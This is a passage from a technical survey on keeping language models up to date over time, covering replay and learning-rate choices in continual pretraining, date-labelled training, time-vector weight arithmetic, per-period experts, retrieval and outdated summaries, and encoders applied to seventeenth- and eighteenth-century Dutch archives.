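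Other remedies for forgetting worked less well than replay. One penalises changes to the weights that matter most for older months. In the larger run, it reduced the extra loss on those months from 0.082 to 0.055, whereas half replay reduced it to 0.007. The penalty also used about 30% more computing time. Another remedy penalises the model for giving different predictions from the previous month's version, but it made no difference. A model with 1 billion parameters forgot slightly more than one with 3 billion.

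The best share depends heavily on the subject. The table shows the larger run's extra loss on text of about the same date as the model. "Periodic retraining" refers to the series of seven models, each trained from scratch, that produced the earlier web-text losses.

| Test text | No replay | α = 1/2 | α = 1/t | Periodic retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All web text | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
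| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Stack Overflow, a programming question site | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| Answers from a mathematics site | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |

Replay improved the model's performance on mathematics and NumPy but worsened it on PyTorch and Stack Overflow. Replaying text from 2013 to 2015 uses tokens on pages written before PyTorch existed. With α = 1/t, the model's perplexity on the PyTorch documentation was about 13% higher than with no replay. Without replay, successive versions of the model got better at predicting NumPy's documentation until about 2016, then lost that ability over the following eight years.

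The model without replay forgot much less about names and facts on Wikipedia than about web text in general. When the team scored only the proper nouns in Wikipedia passages that had not changed, the model's extra loss on older months was 0.026, compared with 0.082 on old web text as a whole. Its performance on a given month's Wikipedia text often peaked years after it trained on that month's snapshot. Later crawls still contain the old articles, so training on them unintentionally replays stable facts. Part of what a model forgets about an old crawl may be the formatting of its pages.

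To save tokens, the team tried deleting text that had already appeared within a ten-month window, with mixed results. With half replay, the extra loss fell slightly on Stack Overflow, from 0.065 to 0.059, but more than doubled on NumPy, from 0.038 to 0.088. The team suspects that strict deduplication removes too much text from subjects that are already rare.

Replay also requires access to the old text. Companies that publish a model's weights often keep its corpus private, so anyone updating such a model has to substitute a public corpus covering similar years. Li and colleagues note that some old text may also have to be deleted once the right to keep it expires, which favors a larger α.

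### How large the steps should be

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. In a normal pretraining run, it rises quickly to a peak and then falls smoothly to a small value at the end. This schedule requires knowing in advance when training will end, which is impossible if the model will receive updates indefinitely.

The simplest solution is to repeat a small rise and fall in every update. The peak then matters a great deal. Li and colleagues had used a peak of 0.003 for the initial training. These are the results of different peaks in the monthly updates, without replay, for the smaller run:

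| Peak learning rate in each update | Older months | Same month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.197 | 0.083 |
| 0.0003 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| 0.0001 | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| 0.00005 | 0.062 | 0.034 |
| 0.00003 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Declining from month to month | 0.058 | 0.040 |

The best peak learning rate for current text was one-thirtieth of the original. Higher peaks gave worse results in both columns, while lower peaks reduced forgetting but worsened performance on current text. The declining schedule lowers the peak over the months, so most updates use a rate close to the minimum of 0.00003.

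A short pilot would have missed much of this forgetting. The team chose its settings using only the first ten months, because a real developer couldn't tune on text from the future. Over those ten months, peak learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005 both produced forgetting of 0.002 nats. Over all the months, they produced 0.072 and 0.062 nats, at least 30 times as much as over the first ten.

Earlier recipes by Gupta, Ibrahim and their colleagues recommended returning to roughly the original peak learning rate. Li and colleagues think the disagreement comes from the size and number of the updates, since those recipes involved two or three large rounds of training and their own involved 113 small ones. A third approach suits very large updates. Fabre and colleagues, whose sequential run added about 315 billion tokens for each year, kept the main run at a constant high learning rate of 0.001.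 Whenever they wanted a usable model, they copied the current one and lowered the copy's learning rate over 30,000 steps. Each cooldown processes about 126 billion tokens, so the approach takes a lot of compute for someone who wants a new version every month.

### Training on the years in order

Besides the shuffled model described earlier, Fabre and colleagues pretrained a second 6-billion-parameter model on snapshots from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order. Both models trained on 2.5 trillion tokens.

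On a standard set of tests of language understanding and general knowledge, the sequential model trailed the shuffled one for most of the run, caught up in the last third, and finished level with it. The sequential model did much better on KairosQA, which tests facts that change from year to year. It got 38.6% of the 2024 facts right, while the shuffled model scored close to chance. From 2023 onwards, it also beat considerably larger public models. Each version saved during training did best on the year just before its own cutoff.

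Further training on newer text made the model relatively worse on older facts. The final model's accuracy was 38.6% on facts from 2024 and 32.4% on facts from 2020. The loss was less visible when the model wrote out its answers, probably because the later versions had trained on more text overall.

The comparison has a confound, because the shuffled text came only from snapshots of 2020 to 2024, while the other text also included 2018, 2019 and 2025. The researchers argue that text from 2018 and 2019 is poorer training material and would not have helped. The 2025 text is a bigger problem, because pages crawled in 2025 also contain facts about 2024, such as who held a post or won a prize. Ending the test with facts from 2024 therefore doesn't remove the advantage.

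The amount of 2024 text alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. If the shuffled text was spread evenly, about 500 billion of its tokens came from 2024 snapshots, compared with 315 billion in the sequential run, yet the shuffled model barely beat guessing. The versions saved each year are better evidence, because their peak moves forward with each added year of text, and a mismatch with the shuffled run can't cause that. But measuring how much of the advantage on 2024 facts comes from order would require a shuffled run on the same 2018–2025 text, and nobody has reported one.

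In a side experiment, the team took the version of the model that had reached 2021 and ran its cooldown on text from 2024 instead of 2021. This raised its score on the general tests from 71.7% to 73.2%. Later crawls seem to be somewhat better training material, which supports the suspicion that part of the gap between forward and backward losses is unrelated to dates.

Fabre and colleagues tried two ways to recover the older facts. Averaging the weights of versions from different years produced worse models than the final version in every year tested. Replaying 2020 text in equal parts with new 2025 text during the last 30,000 steps recovered a little accuracy on the multiple-choice questions but lowered accuracy on 2021 to 2025.

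This is compatible with the success of replay in TiC-LM, which measured the loss on ordinary text, where old and new pages mostly don't contradict each other. With KairosQA, the old and new pages do contradict each other, so replaying a page from 2020 strengthens the 2020 answer at the expense of the current one, unless the model can connect each answer with its date.

### Order and the cost of later updates

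Training on text in chronological order may also make a model easier to update later. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) tested this with invented biographies, so they could change the order of the facts without changing the facts themselves. For their smallest models, they generated 25,000 people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer, and wrote 1,000 short records per person covering 2000 to 2024. They trained some models on each person's records in date order and others on completely shuffled records.

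They then changed one fact, such as a person's employer in 2020, and trained a small add-on set of weights on the corrected sentence. They counted the training steps until the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Model size | Year stated in the records | Steps, date order | Steps, shuffled | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | yes | 53 | 73 | 27% |
| 110 million | no | 51 | 88 | 42% |
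| 682 million | yes | 54 | 87.5 | 38% |
| 682 million | no | 49 | 118 | 58% |

Adding a fact about a new person showed savings in the same range. To explain them, Zhao and Zhu derived a formula for the number of steps:

```
predicted steps = D / (η × A × ‖g‖)

D      log-probability of the old answer minus that of the new one, before the update
η      learning rate
‖g‖    size of the first gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries)
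A      a constant, fitted once for all the models
```

Models trained in date order had larger first gradients, so each step moved them further, but they generally did not start much closer to the new answer. The formula's predictions correlate with the real step counts at 0.91, but they are rough for individual pairs. For the smallest models with stated years, the gap D was 1.03 times as large in the date-ordered model and the gradient was 2.02 times as large. The formula therefore predicts that the date-ordered model would need about 49% fewer steps, but it actually needed 27% fewer.

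The same experiment suggests why date order leads to forgetting. In date order, consecutive records about one person usually name the same employer, since people rarely change jobs, so a model can predict the next record well while ignoring the year. As a result, the date-ordered models answered well about the period they had just trained on and poorly about earlier ones. When the records are shuffled, different employers for the same person appear close together, and the model needs the year to predict the right one.

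A mixed arrangement avoided most of this trade-off. Zhao and Zhu shuffled the older records and put only those from 2021 to 2024 in date order. The model answered accurately about both the past and the present, and needed 16% to 44% fewer steps per update than a model trained on the same records fully shuffled. They also briefly continued pretraining an existing model, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on records about people in this mixed order. Its accuracy on current facts rose from 42% to 98%. The original Gemma needed 1.3 times as many steps as this model for each later update, and a copy trained on the same records fully shuffled needed 1.8 times as many, so the shuffled training had made Gemma harder to update.

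These records repeat a few attributes in fixed sentence patterns and can include the year, while web text is much messier. The measure also covers only the number of steps needed for small corrections, not for a month of new text. Fabre and colleagues have released their sequential models, so the idea could be tested on a model trained on real crawls.

### When to start again from scratch

TiC-LM's main result is that updating a model can match periodic retraining with far fewer training tokens. The best all-round recipe combined the larger budget, half replay and the declining learning rate. On web text, its average extra losses were −0.002 for older months, 0.016 for the same month and 0.154 for later ones, compared with −0.003, 0.037 and 0.163 for periodic retraining. The seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many as the updated model's 440 billion.

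The comparison favours updating in one respect, because each retrained model had only as many tokens as the smaller run would have used by the same date. By the end, the updated model had trained on twice as much text as the retrained one. When both had equal amounts, updating did worse, with losses of 0.025, 0.055 and 0.171. Updating saves tokens by reusing earlier training, but the saving depends on needing a current model throughout the period. Someone who needed a good model only in July 2024 could have trained one from scratch on 220 billion tokens, fewer than the 330 billion used by the 113 larger updates.

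At 2.92 billion tokens per update, about 75 updates take as much compute as one 220-billion-token training run. Common Crawl released 114 snapshots in a little over eleven years, so one update per snapshot would reach that total in roughly seven years. Over a year or two, updating takes far less compute than retraining, so the choice depends on whether the old model is still a good foundation.

Continued training has some lasting disadvantages. On a set of 22 standard tests, the model retrained on everything scored 50.6%. The recipe that matched periodic retraining on web text scored 49.3%, and the same recipe without the declining learning rate scored 50.1%. Repeated runs vary by about 0.3 points, so the 1.3-point gap between the first two scores is probably real. Part of that gap comes from starting with the 2013 weights, because a model that started with them and then trained on all the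 later months at once scored only 49.9%. The updated models also remained worse on NumPy's documentation. An updated model also keeps its original vocabulary of word pieces. The team held this vocabulary fixed for all eleven years and names this as an open question.

For most organisations, starting again means switching to a newer model that someone else has trained. The same comparison applies, but the cost of moving and re-testing replaces the cost of pretraining.

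Anyone training a new model has to decide how far back its corpus should go. Thomas and colleagues pretrained pairs of models at successive cutoffs. One model in each pair was trained on all FineWeb text up to the cutoff, and the other only on text from the final five years before it. They compared the models' perplexity on the following year's text, using five combinations of training settings. The five-year models usually did better on web text and PubMed, but neither type had a clear advantage on arXiv.

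The models were small and trained on 8.2 billion tokens each, so they would have had enough text without the older years. A large model might run out of good recent text and benefit from the older text. The researchers suggest sampling old text less the older it is, rather than discarding it, although they compared only the two extremes.

Testing both models on the newest text from the target subject can show which corpus is better. The model that did better on the latest year's text also did better on the next year's in 97% of cases. On web text, five-year-old test results indicated the right model only 51% of the time, no better than chance, while on PubMed and arXiv old results remained about as reliable as new ones.

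## Date labels, weight changes and retrieved documents

Continued pretraining updates a model's weights by training it on new text. Methods that need less compute mostly help a model use what it has already learned, either by linking each answer to its date or by steering the model towards one year. Information from after the corpus time window still has to come from text of that period, and the quickest way to supply it is to put documents in the prompt.

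### Writing the year in front of the training text

Replaying old pages can strengthen an outdated answer because ordinary training text does nothing to connect the answer with its year. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* describes a simple remedy, which is to put the year in front of every training text. The researchers took T5 and trained it for another 300,000 steps on news from 2010 to 2018, with a million articles from each year. They hid a name or a date in each sentence and trained the model to fill the gap, maximising

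```
sum over all examples of  log P( y | t, x )

x   the sentence with its gap
y   the missing name or date
t   the year of the article, as a prefix such as "year: 2014"
```

Articles from different years complete "LeBron James plays for the ..." with "Cavaliers" or "Lakers". The date prefix lets the model learn one answer for each year instead of having to split its probability between the two teams.

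The researchers compared the labelled model with one trained on the same text without labels, and with nine models, each trained on text from a single year. They tested factual memory on 50,310 fill-in-the-gap questions whose answers change over time, scored by F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. They also measured perplexity on the hidden names and dates in news articles.

| Model | Facts, 2010–2018 | Facts, 2019–2020 | Perplexity, 2010–2018 | Perplexity, 2019–2020 |
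|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 28.1 | 19.8 | 11.68 | 14.37 |
| Nine one-year models | 28.5 | 21.8 | 13.62 | 23.30 |
| Year labels | 29.6 | 22.2 | 11.33 | 13.58 |

Inside the window, date labels added 1.5 points. The gain was larger for the 11-billion-parameter T5 (2.1 points over all years). The 110-million-parameter version gained nothing, perhaps because it was too small to store a separate answer for each year.

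None of the models predicted a fact that changed after 2018. The labelled model did better on 2019 and 2020 because it more often gave facts from its training text that were still true. When asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, the unlabelled model named Janet Yellen, who had left the post in early 2018. The labelled model named her successor, Jerome Powell, who already appeared in the training text.

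Labels also made the model's confidence better reflect how likely a fact was to have changed. The researchers wrote 86 questions about future years in three groups: facts that change often (the host city of a basketball all-star game), rarely, or never (the location of the Space Needle). Every answer was a large American city or a country, so they could measure entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers. The labelled model's entropy rose fastest for the facts that change often and stayed nearly flat for the others until 2022. After that it rose even for landmarks, so the benefit lasted about four years past the end of the training text. A version of T5 without the news training had low entropy on every group in every year, so it was confident even about facts that were likely to have changed.

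Third, date labels reduce the training needed to update a model. The researchers updated the labelled and unlabelled models with 2019 news, mixed in various proportions with the older articles. The unlabelled model improved on 2019 but got worse on 2010 to 2018 at every proportion. The labelled model lost very little on the older years until new articles made up more than 60% of the mix. With an even mix, it needed 10,000 steps to match a labelled model that had trained for 300,000 steps on all the years together.

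Date labelling needs dated text, and most web corpora give only a crawl date. Even a correct publication date can mislead, because a 2018 article may describe a 1995 event. When the method fails, the model usually gives a plausible answer from the last labelled year, so the most useful test questions are those whose answers changed just after that year.

### Choosing a year inside the window

A model trained without date labels may still have learned the right answer for each year but give the answer for the wrong year. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues tested this in *Set the Clock* (2024) with questions built from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 70B has a pretraining cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

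They tried three ways to move it to a later year:

- Prompting adds "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question, along with five solved examples for that year.
- Target-year fine-tuning trains the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers. The training text never mentions the year, so the model has to change its default.
- Adaptive fine-tuning looks for the latest year whose answer the model seems to know for each question. It then trains the model to state that year before it answers.

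The table gives F1 scores against the correct answers for 2022, for 2021, and for whichever year between 2000 and 2023 fits the reply best.

| Llama 2 70B | 2022 answers | 2021 answers | Best-fitting year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.2 | 19.8 | 55.9 |
| Prompted for 2022 | 27.4 | 23.9 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 23.7 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned to 2021 | 20.8 | 29.2 | 56.7 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 23.5 | 57.9 |

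Fine-tuning to 2022 raised the model's score on 2022 answers by 62% but barely changed how many of its answers were right for at least one year (last column). That number should have risen if the training had taught the model new facts. Instead, the model chose recent answers more often.

Other results fit this reading. The training and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, and the model improved no more on test questions that resembled training questions than on the rest. Zhao and colleagues also sampled ten answers per question from the model and built the fine-tuning set from questions it sometimes got right. The 13-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher after fine-tuning on these 5,000 questions than on the full training set of about 10,000 (20.5 against 19.8). If fine-tuning had worked by teaching new facts, the larger set would have had the advantage.

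The method therefore stops working at the end of the window, and in practice somewhat before it. When the team fine-tuned the 70B model to various years between 2010 and 2023, it scored highest with 2019 as the target, and lower with 2022 or 2023 than with 2010. The corpus probably contained too little text about the last years for the model to have learned much that fine-tuning could recover.

Prompting achieved almost all of the gain (10.2 points out of 10.7) without any training, so it is sensible to try first. Ordinary instruction tuning is not a substitute, since Tülu 2, an instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, scored 16.2 on 2022 answers. A model steered toward a year that its training text barely covers still words its answers just as confidently, and many of them remain out of date. Adaptive fine-tuning loses two points on 2022 answers but attaches a year to each reply,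 so the reader can see when to check it.

A model can treat roughly the right year as the present and still recall outdated facts. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates which year a model treats as the present from the verb tenses it associates with different years. Across 13 models, these estimates differed from the stated cutoffs by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia perplexity test. For RedPajama's 7-billion-parameter model, the verb-tense estimate was January 2023, more than three years later than the perplexity estimate.

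Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, looked for the internal parts of small models that handle years. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, they found 31 features, mostly in the early layers, that respond to any year in a prompt. For questions about 2020, an answer that stated the year was normally more probable than one phrased relative to the present, by 0.052. Inverting the 31 features made the relative phrasing more probable by 0.036, while inverting 31 random features left the original difference at 0.050. Adjusting such features might eventually be a way to choose the year a model answers for using little compute, although earlier attempts had mixed results. It would still only select among facts that the model has already learned.

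### Adding and averaging weights

The time vector is another way to move a model between years. Nylund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on text from one year and subtracted the original weights:

```
τ(year) = θ(year) − θ(original)
```

Here θ stands for all the weights of a model, so the time vector τ records how far each weight moved. Vectors from neighbouring years point in similar directions, which suggested that a mixture of two might suit the years between them:

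```
θ(between) = θ(original) + α × τ(first year) + (1 − α) × τ(last year)
```

An invented model with two weights shows the midpoint, where α is 0.5:

```
original weights             0.50   −0.20
fine-tuned on 2012           0.54   −0.26      τ(2012) =  0.04   −0.06
fine-tuned on 2016           0.48   −0.22      τ(2016) = −0.02   −0.02

average of the two vectors   0.01   −0.04
estimated model for 2014     0.51   −0.24
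```

This requires no text from 2014 and no further training. The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter T5, averaged over the years between the first and the last, which were 2012 and 2016 for the two news tasks and 2015 and 2020 for the party task.

| Model | News perplexity | News summaries (Rouge-L) | Party of a tweet's author (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the first year | 13.92 | 38.6 | 68.9 |
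| Fine-tuned on the last year | 13.84 | 35.1 | 69.7 |
| Midpoint of the two | 13.77 | 38.9 | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuned on the test year | 13.65 | 42.4 | 83.4 |

On the party task, the midpoint recovered more than half of the loss. Part of that gain may reflect the reversal in party balance rather than any change in language, since averaging models from the two ends would move guesses on ambiguous tweets toward the balance of the middle years. On news summaries, the midpoint was barely better than the model from the first year. Choosing the best α for each test year raised that score to 40.1, but that requires labels from the year being tested.

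For years beyond the last labelled data, the team combined three vectors. Suppose that someone has labelled tweets from 2015 only, and unlabelled text from both 2015 and 2020:

```
τ(task, 2020) ≈ a × τ(task, 2015) + b × τ(text, 2020) − c × τ(text, 2015)
```

The last two terms estimate how language changed between the two years, and the first keeps what the model learned about the task. The improvement over the 2015 classifier grew with the distance in years from 2015, but the results varied a good deal by model size. The smallest T5 gained nothing on the party task, and the middle-sized one got worse on text from 2016 and 2017 but improved on text from 2019 and 2020.

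These gains are probably overstated. For each target year, the team tried 324 combinations of a, b and c and reported the best. A user would need labelled data from that year to find it. Rescaling the old task vector with no newer text also improved many scores, so only part of the gain comes from information about the later year.

Averaging the vectors of all the years did not produce a good general model. For the smallest T5, the average scored 60.8 on the party task, compared with 71.0 for the best single-year model and 78.5 for a model fine-tuned on all the years together. Interpolation is therefore useful for filling a gap between two dated sets of labels, but training on all the data works better when every year is available.

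Nylund and colleagues also moved parts of the 2020 party classifier into the 2015 one. Replacing only the embeddings left the score on 2020 tweets at 59.0. Replacing everything except the embeddings raised it to 79.9, almost the same as the full 2020 model's score. This matches the earlier result that updating embeddings alone helped little on more recent news, so swapping the vocabulary weights alone is a poor shortcut.

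### Training on words whose meaning changed

Ordinary continued pretraining spends most of its steps on words that haven't changed. Su, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Temporal Generalization of Pre-trained Language Models with Lexical Semantic Change*, directed it at the words that had. They worked with BERT, an older Google model that learns by filling in hidden words, and chose which words to hide in four steps:

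1. Extract candidate keywords from the text of each period.
2. Collect sentences that contain each keyword and use BERT to turn each occurrence into a list of numbers.
3. Group similar occurrences, so that each group roughly corresponds to one use of the word, and compute the share of occurrences in each group for each period.
4. Rank the words by how much these shares differ between the periods, and hide the top 500 first during training.

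The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the shares are the same. For a word with two uses, in an invented example:

```
shares in the old period (p)     0.8   0.2       entropy H(p) = 0.50
shares in the new period (q)     0.4   0.6       entropy H(q) = 0.67
average of the two               0.6   0.4       entropy      = 0.67

divergence = 0.67 − (0.50 + 0.67)/2 ≈ 0.09
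```

After this training, the team fine-tuned on older labels and tested on newer text. Average F1 was higher than with ordinary continued pretraining on the same text: 86.3 versus 84.4 on sorting scientific abstracts by subject, 82.2 versus 81.4 on finding names in tweets, 70.6 versus 69.5 on the party task, and 41.7 versus 40.0 on political posts on Reddit.

The gains are consistent, but much of the benefit may come from practice on informative words of any date rather than from bringing the model up to date. On the scientific abstracts, the team tried continuing pretraining on text from the same years as the labels, with none from the test year. Hiding the selected words then gave 85.6, which still beat ordinary continued pretraining on text from the test year. Su and colleagues also concede that their selection picks up names and numbers whose meaning hasn't changed. Only about 10% of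 the candidates they sampled had a divergence of 0.05 or more.

The method can add a new sense of a word only if that sense appears often enough in the new text to form a group. It also relies on hiding words, so a model that predicts the next token would need a different version, such as one that gives extra weight to the loss on the selected words.

### A separate expert for each period

The methods so far adjust a single model. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, instead trained six small models, called experts, on web text from 2013–2014, 2015–2016 and so on up to 2023–2024. For a question about a given year, the system ignores every expert from a later period and averages the predictions of the rest:

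```
P(next token) = Σ w(k) × P(next token | expert k),   experts up to the question's year only
```

Suppose the question is about 2018 and the three eligible experts assign probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 to the correct token. With equal weights, the combined probability is only 0.3 because the two older experts lower the average. The team therefore also trained a small network, the router, to set the weights from the question.

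On about 10,000 multiple-choice questions whose answers change over time, the routed versions scored about 3% higher than public models with about 3 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.2, although each expert had only 480 million. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because the only date information the public models received was a mention of the year in the prompt.

The best version had weaker general ability, averaging 49.6% on eight standard tests, compared with 52.5% for a single model, the same size as one expert, that was trained on all 100 billion tokens. The six experts also use up to six times as much computation per token when the system answers.

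Faro and colleagues divided the text by crawl date, so the mask keeps out later knowledge. But the 2023–2024 expert still trained on many older pages and may give an outdated answer for 2024. To extend coverage, a developer would train a new expert on text from the new period and leave the existing experts unchanged, so they would lose no knowledge. The existing slices held between 9 and 25 billion tokens each, so training a new expert would be a modest pretraining run, though it would take more training than any other method in this section. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a variant without mixing, in which each cutoff year has its own model and the user picks one.

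### Supplying documents in the prompt

None of the low-compute weight changes gives a model reliable knowledge of a fact it never trained on. A retrieved document in the prompt can supply such a fact, because even an outdated model can copy a new word from its context. Copying also works well alongside training. When Lazaridou and colleagues updated the weights on each article as it arrived, perplexity on a new word's second mention, with the first still in context, fell from 76 to 44.

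Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, so it supplies names and facts but won't make the model better at reading unfamiliar prose. The search can also miss relevant documents. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* gives the example of someone who asks which countries the 2020 hurricane season affected. A relevant passage might say only that "Iota" caused damage in Nicaragua. A search component trained on text from before 2020 may not connect Iota with hurricanes, and so may miss the passage.

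A search can also return an outdated copy of a page. If a document has no date, a retriever (the program that selects documents for a question) may help to estimate one. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) describes retrievers that each specialise in a period. A classifier that combined several of them dated documents better than one built on a single retriever trained on all the periods.

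### When memory overrides the document

A model can repeat what it learned in training even when the prompt contains a document with the correct information. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* with a benchmark called TempoSum. They used Wikidata to find politicians whose positions had changed after 2019, then collected BBC and CNN articles from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned them. The main model was PEGASUS, a Google summarisation model whose training text ended before these articles. Given a 2021 article about President Joe Biden's vaccine plans, PEGASUS called Biden the vice president in its summary. Given a 2020 article on the British lockdown that named Boris Johnson, it wrote about "Prime Minister David Cameron".

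The researchers manually rated summaries of 150 newer articles from each outlet. "Unsupported" in the table means content that the article doesn't back up, and "outdated" means unsupported content that used to be true. CLIFF and ENT are published methods for making summaries more faithful.

| Summariser | BBC, unsupported | BBC, outdated | CNN, unsupported | CNN, outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 61.1% | 39.8% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
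| PEGASUS with CLIFF | 41.7% | 25.0% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| PEGASUS with ENT | 61.1% | 44.4% | 40.9% | 3.9% |

The tenfold difference in outdated content between the BBC and CNN summaries probably comes from the fine-tuning examples. Many BBC reference summaries contain names that the article doesn't mention, so fine-tuning on them trains a model to add names from memory. CNN's reference summaries mostly reuse the article's wording. Anyone who fine-tunes a model to answer from documents should drop examples whose answers contain information that isn't in the document.

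Cheang and colleagues also attribute some of the outdated content to pretraining, because a model without pretraining produced less of it on the BBC articles (33.3%). This evidence is weak because the percentages correspond to 43 and 36 summaries out of 108, a difference that could easily be chance. The 108 appear to be the summaries on which both raters agreed. The unpretrained model's high rate is more informative, since it shows that fine-tuning on old articles can produce outdated names by itself.

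Neither remedy was dependable. CLIFF, which trains the model to tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, helped on BBC articles but hurt on CNN articles. ENT copies names from the article, but it misses phrases such as "the prime minister", which aren't names. Automatic checks of faithfulness were poor substitutes for human readers. The better of the two had a correlation with human ratings of only 0.32 on newer BBC articles and 0.38 on newer CNN articles.

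### Testing a model that can search

PEGASUS is small and old. Current models can search the web for themselves, but they may still fail to use what they find. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examines this failure with 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff of any model in the study. They include regulatory records on drugs, financial figures, sports results and facts about people. The study tests OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with its own web search. In a second setting, each model receives the same ten stored search results for a question and can open the pages, so differences between models can't come from the search engine.

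Three features of this design are worth copying:

- It includes control facts that did not change. Without them, a model that assumes everything has changed would look well informed.
- It measures how often a model searches but opens no page, relying only on the short previews in the list of results.
- Some prompts aren't questions about recent events at all. One type asks the model to find the single outdated line in a sheet of otherwise true facts, and another asks for a source for a claim that the prompt supplies. A model has less reason to search when the outdated fact is already in the prompt.

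Without search, Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly, presumably by inference or lucky guesses. The baseline for a score with search should therefore be 23.3%, not zero.

*LiveNewsBench* (2026) draws its questions from recent news and requires that they can't be answered with knowledge from before April 2025. The questions need several searches, and the instructions for writing them exclude facts that are likely to change. The benchmark is a good test of whether a model can find information, but the model usually has no old answer to these questions, so a high score is weak evidence that it would give up an outdated answer.

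To find out which failure affects a particular system, a user can ask the same questions about changed facts in three ways and count the outdated answers separately from other errors. In an invented example with 100 questions:

```
                                  current answer   outdated answer   other error
no documents                            20               65              15
correct document in the prompt          88                9               3
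model searches for itself               75               15              10
```

For the nine outdated answers in the second row, the model relied on its memory over a correct document. A better search engine won't fix these errors, but different fine-tuning examples or a more explicit prompt might. The third row has six more outdated answers and seven more errors of other kinds, which occurred because the model skipped a search, didn't open a page, or relied on an old page. The search logs for those questions will show which of these caused each error.

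## Using modern models on texts from earlier centuries

Retrieval can't help a model that handles a period's prose poorly. Older web pages rarely cause this problem, since a model performs almost as well on earlier years that its corpus covers as on recent ones. Text from before about 1800 is harder because its spelling, vocabulary and subjects differ from those of modern prose.

### Why old prose is hard for a modern model

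Western European languages settled their spelling only around the eighteenth or nineteenth century, as Manjavacas and Fonteyn (2022) point out in *Adapting vs. Pre-Training Language Models for Historical Languages*. Before then, one Dutch clerk might write "olie" for oil and another "olij". A modern model's tokeniser, which divides text into pieces, learned those pieces from modern text, so it breaks unfamiliar spellings into fragments that carry little meaning.

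Verkijk and Vossen (2026), in *Out-of-Tune rather than Fine-Tuned*, studied the effect in the archives of the Dutch East India Company, which was active from 1602 to 1799. They tested encoders, models that turn each piece of text into a list of numbers and don't write replies. Cosine similarity measures how alike a model treats two words, with 1 meaning that their lists point in the same direction. RobBERT, an encoder trained on modern Dutch, splits "olij" (oil) into "ol" and "ij", and "oliphanten" (elephants) into "ol", "ip", "h" and "anten". Its similarity between these two words was 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.80 between "olij" and another spelling of oil.

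The two researchers then tested whether each model grouped words for trade goods together. They subtracted the average similarity among random strings from the average similarity among the trade words, then divided by the standard deviation of the random similarities. A score of 1 therefore means that words for trade goods are, on average, one standard deviation more alike than random strings.

| Encoder | Pretraining text | Pieces for 505 words | Grouping of trade goods |
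|---|---|---|---|
| GloBERTise | The company's archive only | 1,004 | 1.25 |
| GysBERT | Dutch, 1500–1950 | 944 | 0.44 |
| mBERT | Wikipedia in many languages | 1,216 | 0.43 |
| BERTje | Modern Dutch | 1,221 | 0.26 |
| XLM-R | Wikipedia and web text in 100 languages | 1,161 | −0.48 |
| RobBERT | Modern Dutch | 1,131 | −0.84 |

Word splitting explains little of this, since BERTje broke the words into more pieces than RobBERT and still grouped them better. Verkijk and Vossen attribute most of the difference to missing knowledge of the world the archive describes, in which cowrie shells were money and elephants were gifts for local kings.

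A change in a word's meaning is harder to notice than an odd spelling because the word looks familiar. Manjavacas and Fonteyn cite error analyses in which present-day models gave historical words their present-day senses. They also distinguish spelling variation, which follows patterns a model can learn from context, from scanning errors, which are close to random.

Modern corpora contain some relevant text, but not much. As a rough guide, Verkijk and Vossen (2026), in *ROBE*, compared the number of Google results for two Dutch words. "Boot" (boat) returned 1.4 billion, and "fregat", a type of ship the company commonly used, returned 1.5 million.

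### Finding events in the Dutch archive

Verkijk and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning makes up for this. The archive holds more than five million handwritten pages, which software had transcribed with errors. On 107 pages, pairs of trained historians had marked the words that referred to events of interest to the project, such as a transport or a mutiny. They had also marked indirect references, such as "the king's widow", which implies a death. About 8.3% of tokens referred to an event. The models had to decide whether each token did, but not which type of event it was.

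The pages came from 15 documents dated between 1618 and 1777. The team held out one document for testing, fine-tuned on the other 14, and repeated this until every document had been the test document. They ran each split five times with different random seeds, which produced 450 fine-tuned models across six encoders. As an upper bound, the team pretrained GloBERTise from scratch on the archive's 6 gigabytes of text, using one graphics processor, then fine-tuned and tested it the same way.

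In the table, precision is the share of marked tokens that were correct, and recall is the share of true event tokens that the model found. The last column is the standard deviation of F1 across seeds.

| Model | Parameters | Precision | Recall | F1 | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloBERTise | 117 million | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.021 |
| mBERT | 179 million | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.021 |
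| GysBERT | 110 million | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.027 |
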